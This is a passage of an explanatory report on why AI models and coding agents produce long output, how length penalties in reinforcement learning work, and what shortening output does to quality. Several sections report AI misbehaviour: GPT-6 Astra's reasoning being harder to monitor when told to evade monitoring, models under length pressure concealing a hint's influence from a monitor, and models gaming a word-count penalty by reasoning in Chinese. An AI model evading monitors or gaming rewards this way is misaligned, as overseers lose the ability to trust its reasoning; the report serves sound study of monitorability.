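Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 takes far fewer steps than its predecessor. Each model made three attempts at each of 100 difficult tasks from FrontierCode, a benchmark designed to test whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

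| Model and effort setting | Mean steps per attempt | Change from SWE-1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 127 | |
| SWE-2, medium | 53 | −58% |
| SWE-2, high | 80 | −37% |
| SWE-2, max | 98 | −23% |

At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less per attempt. Its median attempt made a first substantial edit after 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7. The saving therefore came partly from less reading before the first edit. Users had complained about too much of this reading.

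Cognition trained all the effort settings in one run with the reward

R = S − λₑ · C

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is the price that training puts on cost at effort setting e. The company wanted the penalty to reflect what users actually pay. Unlike a reward for success alone, this one makes an extra step worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than λₑ times its cost.

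Suppose λ is 0.10 per dollar at medium effort and 0.01 at max. Another round of testing costs $0.50 and raises the chance of success from 80% to 83%, a gain of 0.03. At medium effort the penalty is 0.05, which is more than the gain, so training discourages the extra round. At max the penalty is 0.005, which is less than the gain, so training encourages the extra round.

Cognition chose each λ from the starting model's Pareto frontier, the curve of the best scores it could reach at each cost. The slope of this curve is the extra success gained per additional dollar. If λ equals the slope, the starting model can't increase its reward by spending slightly more or less, so training has to raise the reward by getting more success for the same money. A smaller λ would push the model towards longer work, and a larger one towards shorter work.

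This kind of penalty also applies to failed attempts. If a task would cost $3 and the model has only a 5% chance of success, the average reward for trying at medium effort is 0.05 − 0.30, or −0.25, while the reward for giving up at once is about zero. Training could therefore teach a model to abandon hard tasks early, though SWE-2's benchmark scores give no sign that this was a serious problem.

Other changes besides the penalty could have reduced the number of steps. SWE-2 started from a different model, Kimi K3, which has almost three times as many parameters as the base of SWE-1.7. Kimi K3's developers had already trained it with token budgets and separate effort settings. Cognition also tripled the number of practice tasks. It attributes the more focused exploration to the model's higher intelligence and says only that it believes the cost penalties helped.

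Comparing SWE-2 with Kimi K3, its starting model, is more informative about reinforcement learning. Cognition's training raised the score on the same 100 tasks from 44.2% to 50.0%, and the company reports an improvement along the entire cost–performance curve. If so, more reinforcement learning made it possible to match Kimi K3's score at a lower cost, because the reward took cost into account.

### The length-weighted baseline

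Another part of Cognition's method may affect length without any explicit penalty. Since SWE-1.6, the company has used what it calls a length-weighted reward baseline, which it credits with making training much more stable. The baseline is the number that training subtracts from a reward to obtain the advantage. In GRPO it is the plain average of the group's rewards. The natural length-weighted version is an average in which longer attempts count for more:

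b = Σᵢ ℓᵢ · Rᵢ / Σᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the length of attempt i and Rᵢ is its reward. If this is what Cognition uses and every token has equal weight, the length mass in Han and colleagues' analysis is always zero:

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) · ℓᵢ = Σᵢ ℓᵢ · Rᵢ − b · Σᵢ ℓᵢ = 0

In the earlier example of four successful attempts of 600 tokens and four failed ones of 900, the weighted baseline is 2,400/6,000, or 0.4. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.6, and each failed one −0.4. Multiplying these advantages by the total tokens in each group gives +1,440 and −1,440, which cancel. With the plain average as the baseline, the sum was −600.

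Such a baseline would remove the general push that comes from a correlation between length and success. But a model could still learn that a particular kind of step helps, such as running the tests. It could then take more turns, as the SWE-1.6 preview did.

Output length can also swing back and forth during training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that these oscillations had often destabilized the company's earlier runs, and that it now controls the length of attempts during training. If length oscillates, a released model's wordiness depends partly on when its developers stopped training, so a difference between two releases might be partly due to chance.

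### When longer work is the aim

Cognition built SWE-2.1 on Kimi K3, the same base model as SWE-2, but changed the post-training. SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on a newer version of FrontierCode, compared with 24.1% for SWE-2. Cognition had added tasks that take many hours to the training, and it presents the ability to keep working as one of the model's strengths.

The evidence comes from ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Cognition plotted the share of tasks solved against working time, from a few minutes to six hours. The share rose by roughly the same amount each time that time doubled, so going from three hours to six added about as much as going from half an hour to one. Each doubling also added considerably more than it did for the base model.

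The model solved some tasks only after hours of work, so these long attempts aren't verbose in the sense of writing more than the task requires. But each additional success takes longer than the last, and the curve doesn't show whether a model trained with a stricter penalty on token use could have solved the same tasks sooner.

### Longer replies, notes and files from Claude Opus 5

Anthropic discloses much less about its training, but tells developers how its models behave. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the model's replies are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. In an April 2026 report, Anthropic had already called one of those earlier models, Opus 4.7, verbose.

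Opus 5 also writes more while it works. It tends to announce what it is about to do, comments more when it corrects its earlier statements, and often writes longer messages during agent sessions than its predecessors did. The reports, summaries and other documents it saves as files are often longer too. Anthropic provides sample instructions telling the model not to pad these documents with filler sections or redundant summaries.

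Lowering the effort setting can reduce the amount of reasoning, but it does not reliably shorten the visible reply, so Anthropic advises developers to ask for brevity in the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes the model as working "more efficiently than other models", but its replies may still be longer, because a model that reasons less can complete a task for less money while giving the user more to read.

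Anthropic's advice includes no word or token counts, so readers can't tell whether replies grew by 10% or doubled. The statement still deserves some weight, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product and Anthropic has access to far more conversations than outside testers do.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the model's responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing the harm of dangerous behaviour. When it refused to help with coordinated posts from fake accounts, it sometimes explained the refusal in so much detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect such posts. Anthropic's policy experts, who compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, observed this by reading transcripts. These were sensitive requests, so the finding is only limited evidence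 about ordinary ones.

It is less clear whether reply length changed in Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists differences from Opus 5, including progress updates and how the effort setting works, but doesn't list reply length. This could mean that replies are about as long as before. But the same page describes Anthropic's latest models as generally less verbose and names Opus 5, but not Opus 5.5, as an exception. This weakly suggests that Opus 5.5 writes shorter replies than Opus 5.

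Other Claude models don't follow a single trend either. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, as less verbose than earlier models and likely to skip detailed summaries. It said Claude Opus 4.8 gave more regular updates during long tasks. It says Claude Sonnet 5 adjusts the length of its replies to the complexity of the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 sometimes have the opposite fault from Opus 5 and leave users without progress updates during long runs of tool calls.

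Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply at high effort and above, whereas most recent Claude models answer easy questions directly. A user who read only the visible text would not notice this reasoning.

### What users complain about

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic collected informal feedback from employees and outside customers. Some employees complained that the model got caught in loops of self-correction, especially at higher effort, and kept rechecking verified answers. They also complained of dramatic retractions and unprompted apologies. Customers said that it overthought, with worse results at higher effort, but also that it sometimes investigated too little or left instructions unfinished.

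These complaints are mostly about the model's reasoning and work, and Anthropic does not list long replies among the main themes. But the list covers only feedback related to alignment and character, so it may leave out people who just found the answers too long. Anthropic also warns that some of the feedback did not match the trends it found when it tried to measure the behaviour.

The complaints resemble those about Cognition's models. Cognition's engineers saw overthinking and excessive checking in the SWE-1.6 preview, and its customers saw overexploration in SWE-1.7. The similarity suggests a shared problem among agents trained to complete difficult tasks. But the reports don't show how often it occurs, because people are more likely to report a model that wastes their time than one that finishes quickly, and neither company says how many users complained.

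Some of the repeated checking may come from customers' instructions. Anthropic says that Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to, so a prompt written for an older model that tells it to check its work can make it check too much. Removing that instruction saves tokens with no loss of quality. A customer who keeps an old prompt might reasonably conclude that the new model is wasteful, though part of the waste comes from using the two together.

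### Releases that use fewer tokens

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example of a model that uses fewer tokens. When OpenAI released it in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with Claude Fable 5.1, all at their highest effort setting. The costs marked "about" are calculated from the percentage differences the firm published.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
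|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Output tokens per task, Intelligence Index | 27,000 | not given | 78,000 |
| Cost per task, Intelligence Index | $3.26 | about $2.00 | $7.63 |
| Coding Agent Index score | 62 | 55 | 62 |
| Cost per coding task | $7.09 | about $6.20 | about $12 |
| Turns per task, GDPval | 24 | 45 | 60 |

Higher scores don't always require more text. Astra matched Fable 5.1's overall score with about a third of the output tokens. On coding tasks, it scored seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with a third of the tokens.

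A coding task cost about 15% more with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra ($10 instead of $4 per million input tokens, and $50 instead of $20 per million output tokens). If every kind of token had fallen by two thirds, the task would have cost about 17% less. Much of the reduction must therefore have been in cheap tokens, such as cached input, rather than in the more expensive output tokens.

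GDPval, the source of the turn counts in the table, consists of professional tasks from 44 occupations. On these tasks, Astra took roughly half as many turns as GPT-5.6 Sol but scored about 45 Elo points lower. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point gap means that evaluators would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Artificial Analysis also found that presentation quality dropped in another test of long office projects. The shorter work may have reduced quality on these tasks, although a model can also lose such comparisons for reasons unrelated to how long it worked.

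OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra partly explains the lower token use. The company trained the model to include only the context that matters in its documents. It also says Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. On ExploitGym, Astra succeeded on 42.4% of tasks, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used substantially fewer output tokens.

A model's written reasoning can be useful to the people who check its behaviour, even if users never read it. When OpenAI explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra writing fewer steps and partly to its greater control over what it writes on simple tasks.

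Before Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* had already described that model's reasoning as more efficient than GPT-5.4's and advised developers to try low and medium effort again before choosing a higher setting. Google has lowered the cost per task within its Gemini 4 family. Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher. Lower cost is weaker evidence about length because it may come from lower prices as well as from fewer tokens.

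### Separating reinforcement learning from other changes

The harness, meaning the software around a model, can by itself change how long a coding agent works. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested four fixed models with different harnesses across 176 matched settings, using two common benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Because the models did not change, the differences between settings could not have come from training.

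Three parts of the harness mattered in different ways:

- **Context management** shortens or summarizes the history when it threatens to exceed the context window. It let agents continue for longer, mainly by preventing failures from a full window, but otherwise hardly changed how they behaved.
- **Planning** affected when agents stopped. It improved the accuracy of weaker models, while for stronger ones it mostly reduced cost.
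- **The choice of tools** affected how much code an agent wrote at a time. Models that were good with terminal commands worked well with those alone and at a much lower cost. Weaker ones did better with predefined tools.

These findings complicate comparisons of commercial agents, because each developer tends to supply its own harness. In the coding comparison, Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the difference in cost may come from the software rather than the models. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably less affected, since both are OpenAI models, but the harness can also change when a new model is released. With Astra, for instance, OpenAI introduced an optional way for Codex to keep notes when the context window fills up.

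Prompts can also change along with the model. When OpenAI tested Astra on FrontierCode, it added an instruction to avoid excessive test files, unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity, which is close to an instruction to write less. Claude Code can add an instruction about delegating work specifically when it runs Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models. Each delegated task starts another agent that uses its own tokens, so changing such an instruction could greatly affect the total.

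The underlying model may also differ before reinforcement learning begins. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, so either stage could have changed the model's behavior. A more capable starting model may need less exploration, as Cognition believes happened with SWE-2, but it may also attempt harder work and continue for longer before giving up.

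The available information is too limited to attribute the changes in Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to a particular training stage. Anthropic says it screened 15% of Opus 5's reinforcement learning transcripts for its safety assessment, which confirms that it used the method, but it describes the rest of post-training only in general terms. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Both companies used reinforcement learning, yet one model writes longer replies than its predecessors and the other uses fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model's output longer, but the available information doesn't show how much it contributed in either case.

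Some comparisons between Cognition's models hold the starting model constant, so they support a more specific conclusion. The change from SWE-1.5 to the SWE-1.6 preview suggests that a large increase in reinforcement learning can lengthen an agent's work without making its answers wordier. The ablation for the finished SWE-1.6 is stronger evidence because it changed only the length penalty, and it shows that developers can limit the growth in turns. Cognition has not published an equally controlled comparison in which only the amount of reinforcement learning varies.

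## Can output be shortened without losing quality?

Output can usually be shortened somewhat without losing quality. In several experiments, models trained to be brief used about 30% fewer tokens with little or no loss on benchmarks, but cuts of more than half often lowered accuracy. Telling an already trained model to be brief has had more mixed results. Anthropic withdrew such an instruction from its coding agent after scores fell on one evaluation, while another study reports large gains in accuracy from brief answers.

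### Rewarding short correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained two small DeepSeek models to reach correct answers with fewer tokens. The models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and had not gone through reinforcement learning themselves. The reward was

r = c · (1 − α · logistic[(ℓ − μ) / s])

where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the response's length, and α is the strength of the penalty. μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same problem.

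With α at 0.2, a correct response earns 0.90 if its length is average, 0.95 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.85 if it is one standard deviation longer. Even an extremely long correct response earns at least 0.80, while a wrong one earns nothing, so the model cannot gain by giving up early. Dividing by s adapts the penalty to the problem. An extra 500 tokens increases the penalty a lot if all the solutions are about 300 tokens long, but only slightly if their lengths vary by thousands.

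The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (a hard competition).

| Training | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,626 | 92.6% | 4,044 | 93.3% | 13,173 | 55.7% |
| α = 0 | 1,346 | 93.6% | 3,340 | 92.7% | 11,725 | 53.7% |
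| α = 0.1 | 813 | 91.7% | 2,824 | 92.1% | 10,893 | 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249 | 88.9% | 1,978 | 88.3% | 9,209 | 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106 | 82.3% | 1,719 | 83.3% | 9,832 | 51.3% |

With α at 0.1, the model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. But more than half of that saving came from reinforcement learning without the penalty, as the row for α = 0 shows. The penalty reduced token use by the largest percentage on the easiest problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points on it could be due to chance.

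The evidence for the penalty is stronger in the smaller model. Without the penalty, its GSM8K responses grew from 676 to 1,283 tokens while accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.8%. With α at 0.1, its responses averaged 688 tokens and its accuracy was 83.2%, so it kept most of the accuracy gain with hardly any increase in length.

At a setting of 0.4, the larger model lost ten points on both of the easier benchmarks. Arora and Zanette suspect that its responses shrank too fast for it to adapt. But the same setting also cut needless reasoning on a simple question. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model reasoned for more than a page, using fingers, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic, while the trained model reasoned for three sentences. Its visible answer still laid out the sum in two numbered steps.

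The penalty can also become much stronger than a developer intends. If all eight responses in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, which magnifies those small differences. When the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest possible response gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.7, whether α is 0.4 or 0.01. In Arora and Zanette's test, this division made both length and accuracy drop sharply, so they left it out.

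### Accuracy can peak at a middle length

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared Arora and Zanette's penalty with two others at many strengths. Across three small models, accuracy often rose with length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Two programming benchmarks showed the same pattern. But Qwen3-1.7B did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better. Picking the best of many versions after seeing their scores also makes the penalty look somewhat more effective than it is.

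Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem to find out why long reasoning could make answers worse. The most common answer kept improving as responses got longer, even where the average response did not.

Suppose a model with short reasoning solves one problem in all ten attempts and another in only three, giving the same wrong answer in the other seven. It is right 65% of the time, but its most common answer is right on only one problem. A model with longer reasoning might solve each problem in six of ten attempts. It is right only 60% of the time, but its most common answer is right on both problems. Longer reasoning would therefore suit a developer who samples many answers and takes the most common one, while a user who gets a single answer may do better with shorter reasoning.

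### Composer 2's penalty curve

Coding agents are harder to penalize fairly, because one request may need three tool calls and the next three hundred. For its coding model Composer 2, Cursor uses a penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is the effort in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Effort is a weighted sum of reasoning tokens, tool-call tokens, the tokens that tools return, the tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The slope, which is the added penalty per unit of effort, is (1 + kx)^(−q). It starts at 1 and falls as effort grows.

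Cursor does not publish its values for k and q. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). For an attempt that has used 3 units of effort, five more units raise the penalty from 2 to 4. For an attempt that has used 99 units, five more raise it only from 18 to about 18.5. A straight-line penalty with the same starting slope would be 99 for the long attempt, and a model might learn to abandon hard tasks to avoid such large penalties.

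Cursor justifies the curve by saying that users feel each additional bit of effort more on a quick task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. But the formula doesn't account for task difficulty, so a model that has already wasted 99 units on an easy task also receives only a small extra penalty for continuing. The total penalty still discourages this waste, because a successful attempt that uses 3 units scores higher than a successful one that uses 99.

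Because the penalty counts turns and tool output, it also covers needless reading of files. Cursor reports that the model learned efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once, but does not compare it with a model trained without the penalty, so the size of the saving is unknown.

Cursor used separate rewards for coding style and communication, and penalized Composer 2 for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team also watched for new habits during training and added rewards to counter some of them. For example, the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments. Cursor doesn't say whether the length penalty caused this, but it could have if its weights penalized comment tokens less than reasoning tokens. The user would then have had more to read, because comments, unlike reasoning, stay in the code.

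### Waiting until the answers are right

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty on every token can teach a model to end its response before it has finished the problem. Early in training, before the model can solve a problem, writing less may be the easiest way to raise its reward. Arora and Zanette remove this incentive by giving wrong responses zero reward, whatever their length.

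*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a remaining problem, which it calls the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the reward deducts 0.1 per 1,000 tokens from correct responses only. The deductions are 0.1 and 0.2, and the average over all eight responses is 0.0375. Both correct responses lose more than the average, so the penalty weakens the reinforcement of even the short one. If all eight were correct, four at each length, the average deduction would be 0.15 and the penalty would strengthen the reinforcement of the short ones. The penalty therefore most weakens the reinforcement of correct answers to difficult problems, where the model has few successes to learn from. Comparing the lengths of correct responses only with one another avoids this.

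Other methods delay the penalty. Short-RL, which Yuan and colleagues call a "lazy" length penalty, applies only to correct answers and switches off if accuracy on a batch of problems drops, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), the penalty stays at zero until accuracy reaches a threshold, then grows as accuracy improves. The method in *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) rewards longer reasoning at first, then penalizes it once accuracy on validation problems has settled. The argument in each case is that a constant penalty can remove reasoning before the model has learned what that reasoning is useful for.

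A developer can also vary the penalty by problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct response by s^γ, where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem and γ is a constant. If γ is 1, a correct response to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time receives a quarter of the full penalty.

These safeguards respond only to accuracy on the training problems, so if those are all mathematics, a loss in some other skill would not switch the penalty off. In Lamparth and colleagues' chat experiment, a length penalty lowered factual accuracy, which suggests that this is a real risk.

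### Letting quality set the direction

A safeguard that depends on correct answers doesn't work for essays or advice, because no answer is simply right and a reward model gives graded scores instead. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that length should affect only how strongly training reinforces better-than-average answers, never whether training reinforces or suppresses an answer.

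Their method, QGLAS, first computes each answer's advantage from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

A′ = A + λ · h

The factor h lies between 0 and 1. It is above 0 only if the answer has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average answer with a positive advantage. The scale λ is larger when the answers with positive advantages have similar quality scores, and smaller when one is clearly best.

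The following example compares QGLAS with GR³, which divides the quality score by a term that grows with length.

| Answer | Tokens | Quality score | Advantage from quality | Advantage under GR³ | Advantage under QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 0.80 | +0.040 | −0.038 | +0.040 |
| B | 900 | 0.78 | +0.020 | +0.028 | +0.035 |
| C | 600 | 0.70 | −0.060 | +0.011 | −0.060 |

Under GR³, training would suppress the best answer and reinforce the worst. QGLAS leaves both alone and gives a bonus of 0.015 to B, which is nearly as good as A and much shorter. Reversals like GR³'s happen when quality scores are close. When Weng and colleagues tested GR³ on stored answers, it reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.3% when they reduced the same scores to pass or fail.

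Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash were trained on 13,000 open-ended prompts and tested on instruction following, difficult chat requests and creative writing. Token counts include reasoning tokens.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | GLM-4.7-Flash tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
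| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

Both QGLAS models wrote about a quarter less than they had before reinforcement learning and kept nearly all the improvement in their average scores. But GLM-4.7-Flash's instruction-following score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the quality reward alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS, so the quality reward caused most of the decline.

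GR³ did worse here than in Li and colleagues' own experiments, where it halved the length of chat answers without lowering scores. Those models ran without separate reasoning and were tested on different benchmarks, which may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing well, though they tested GR³ at several strengths.

Sign reversals explain only part of the quality gain that GR³ loses. On Qwen3-4B, GR³ kept about 75% of the gain from the quality reward. Setting every reversed advantage to zero raised the share to 87%. A version of QGLAS with a fixed λ never reversed a sign but kept only 82%, so adjusting the bonus to the quality differences in each group seems to matter about as much as preventing sign reversals.

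### Side effects on reasoning

Benchmark scores do not measure whether shorter reasoning is still useful to people who check a model's behaviour. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure. One cut responses off at a fixed limit, another stated a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. They tested three target lengths, for a total of 15 combinations of model and setting.

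To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict the trained model's answer to a slightly changed question, with and without its reasoning on the original question:

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. With a stated target, Olmo's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its gain dropped from 38% to roughly 21%. But under the group reward, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and its gain rose from 30% to 33%, so shorter reasoning alone does not explain the drops.

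In most settings where the gain fell, it fell mainly because the model had become less consistent. In one task, the model had to judge whether a patient had diabetes. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the first group, about half for prediabetic patients, and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. It still named prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably followed that reasoning. Users would notice this loss of quality even without reading the reasoning, because the same patient could get a different answer on a second try.

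Consistency improved on some other tasks. The comparison was with the original models rather than with models given the same mathematics training without length pressure, so the mathematics training may have caused some of the inconsistency.

A second test measured whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect when something has influenced the answer. When the influence was a user's opinions, the monitor's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Misleading hints in medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a wrong option, were harder to detect. With a 512-token target, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

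The monitor classified Qwen3-8B's reasoning as ignoring the hint in 40% of responses that gave the hinted answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument. The drop in the score depended more on how far training had compressed the reasoning than on its final length.

Length penalties can also encourage shortcuts. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which models under a word-count penalty learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a simple counter would register very few words. A more ordinary shortcut is to skip steps that are usually unnecessary. Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty probably had this effect on GSM8K, where the larger model's output fell to 106 tokens per problem and its error rate rose from 7% to 18%.

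### Anthropic's word limits

Developers can also ask for brevity in the prompt, without training. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed a more detailed final response. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Opus 4.7's verbosity made it better at hard problems but increased the number of output tokens.

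Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. After users complained about Claude Code's quality, the company ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

The test removed one line and left the model and the rest of the prompt unchanged, so training can't explain the difference. But the line contained two limits, and the test doesn't separate their effects. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its margin of error, or say whether 3% means percentage points. If a company runs many evaluations, one may drop by chance, though a drop in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it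 might do less damage in another prompt. Anthropic doesn't give token counts, so outsiders can't tell how much the line shortened the output.

Most of the complaints must have had other causes, because users began reporting problems in early March. Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting on March 4 and restored it on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug also kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Anthropic did not measure the bug's effect separately, but these symptoms suggest that an agent uses its earlier text later in a task, even text the user never sees.

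### Accuracy gains from brief answers

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, seems to find that shortening output can improve quality. Asking large models for brief answers raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%, while their median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78.

The gain applies to a small and unusual set of problems. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 questions on school mathematics, science, common sense and reading, and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then tested three small models and four large ones on these 115 questions under different instructions. The instructions to be brief allowed 50 words for a mathematics problem, one sentence of explanation for a multiple-choice question and 10 words for a reading question.

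If accuracy on the other 1,370 questions stayed the same, the improvement would raise accuracy over all 1,485 by about two points. An average loss of 2.2 points on those 1,370 would cancel the gain, and Hakim did not test brevity on them.

Choosing problems that large models get wrong also makes improvement likely under almost any new prompt, because their accuracy has more room to rise than to fall. The small models were chosen for their success, so their accuracy had more room to fall, and it dropped by three points. A reworded prompt that did not ask for brevity would have been a useful control.

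The brief prompts also changed the format of the answer. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt contained only the question, and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it found no clear choice. The brief prompt included an instruction to answer with a letter, so some of the gain may come from answers in which the program could now find a choice. The results on reading questions fit this explanation. Their ordinary prompt already included an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No", while the brief one also included a request for a reason, and the gap between large and small models did not shrink. Hakim suggests instead that reading questions need more elaboration, which is also possible.

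The reversals in the title, where large models overtook small ones, occurred on two benchmarks that contributed 13 and 11 questions. Hakim calls the overall narrowing of the gap an upper bound because the large models he chose were especially prone to the problem.

He proposes that RLHF taught large models to be too thorough, but no experiment in the paper tests this. His model list describes DeepSeek-67B, one of the weakest performers on these problems, as a base model, which would not have had RLHF. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024 and do not reason separately before answering, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

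### What the removed text was doing

The two results can both be right, because the instructions removed different text. Hakim's brief prompt still let the models work through a short problem. When he asked for the answer alone, the large models' accuracy fell from 66.5% to 61.7%, so some of the remaining words were useful. In Claude Code, a note between tool calls stays in the history, and the model can use it many steps later. Cutting "Now I'll open the next file" loses nothing, but keeping "The test fails only in other time zones, so the parser is fine" may save an hour of searching. A 25-word limit applies to both kinds of note.

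The model writes its final response after finishing its work, so limiting that response to 100 words should not make the code worse. If the 3% drop is real, the limit on text between tool calls is the more likely cause, unless the evaluation also graded the final response or continued with further requests.

The effect of shortening output also depends on whether the model can reason outside its answer. Most of Hakim's models could reason only in their answers, which is probably why removing all explanation reduced quality. Claude can reason separately, which should have protected it. It may not have reasoned before every tool call, or the word limits may have led it to do less work in general. Anthropic's report doesn't show which explanation is right.

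A length penalty during training can shorten the answers users read without shortening the reasoning behind them. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) tracked the two separately. Without the penalty, answers grew rapidly while reasoning stayed about as long as before. With it, both grew, but the answers ended up shorter than they did without the penalty. By contrast, lowering the effort setting on Claude Opus 5 reduces reasoning but does not reliably shorten replies.

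Another advantage of training over an instruction is that the model gets feedback on what it cuts. When a reward combines success with brevity, the model tries many shorter versions and loses reward if it drops something it needed. This feedback may be why Cognition's length penalty for SWE-1.6 held down the number of turns without hurting results. A word limit in a prompt provides no such feedback and applies equally to useful notes and filler.

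A developer could test this account by limiting the final response and the text between tool calls separately, each with reasoning switched on and off, and recording both success and total tokens. If the text between tool calls helps the model complete the task, limiting it should reduce success most when reasoning is off. If success falls just as much with reasoning on, the model is probably treating the limit as a request for less effort.

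## What do the extra tokens cost?

Doubling the length of a reply can raise the price of a chat turn by three quarters. In a coding session, doubling everything the agent tells its user may add only 5% to the price, because most of the bill comes from the code the agent writes, its reasoning and the history it rereads.

### How a bill is made up

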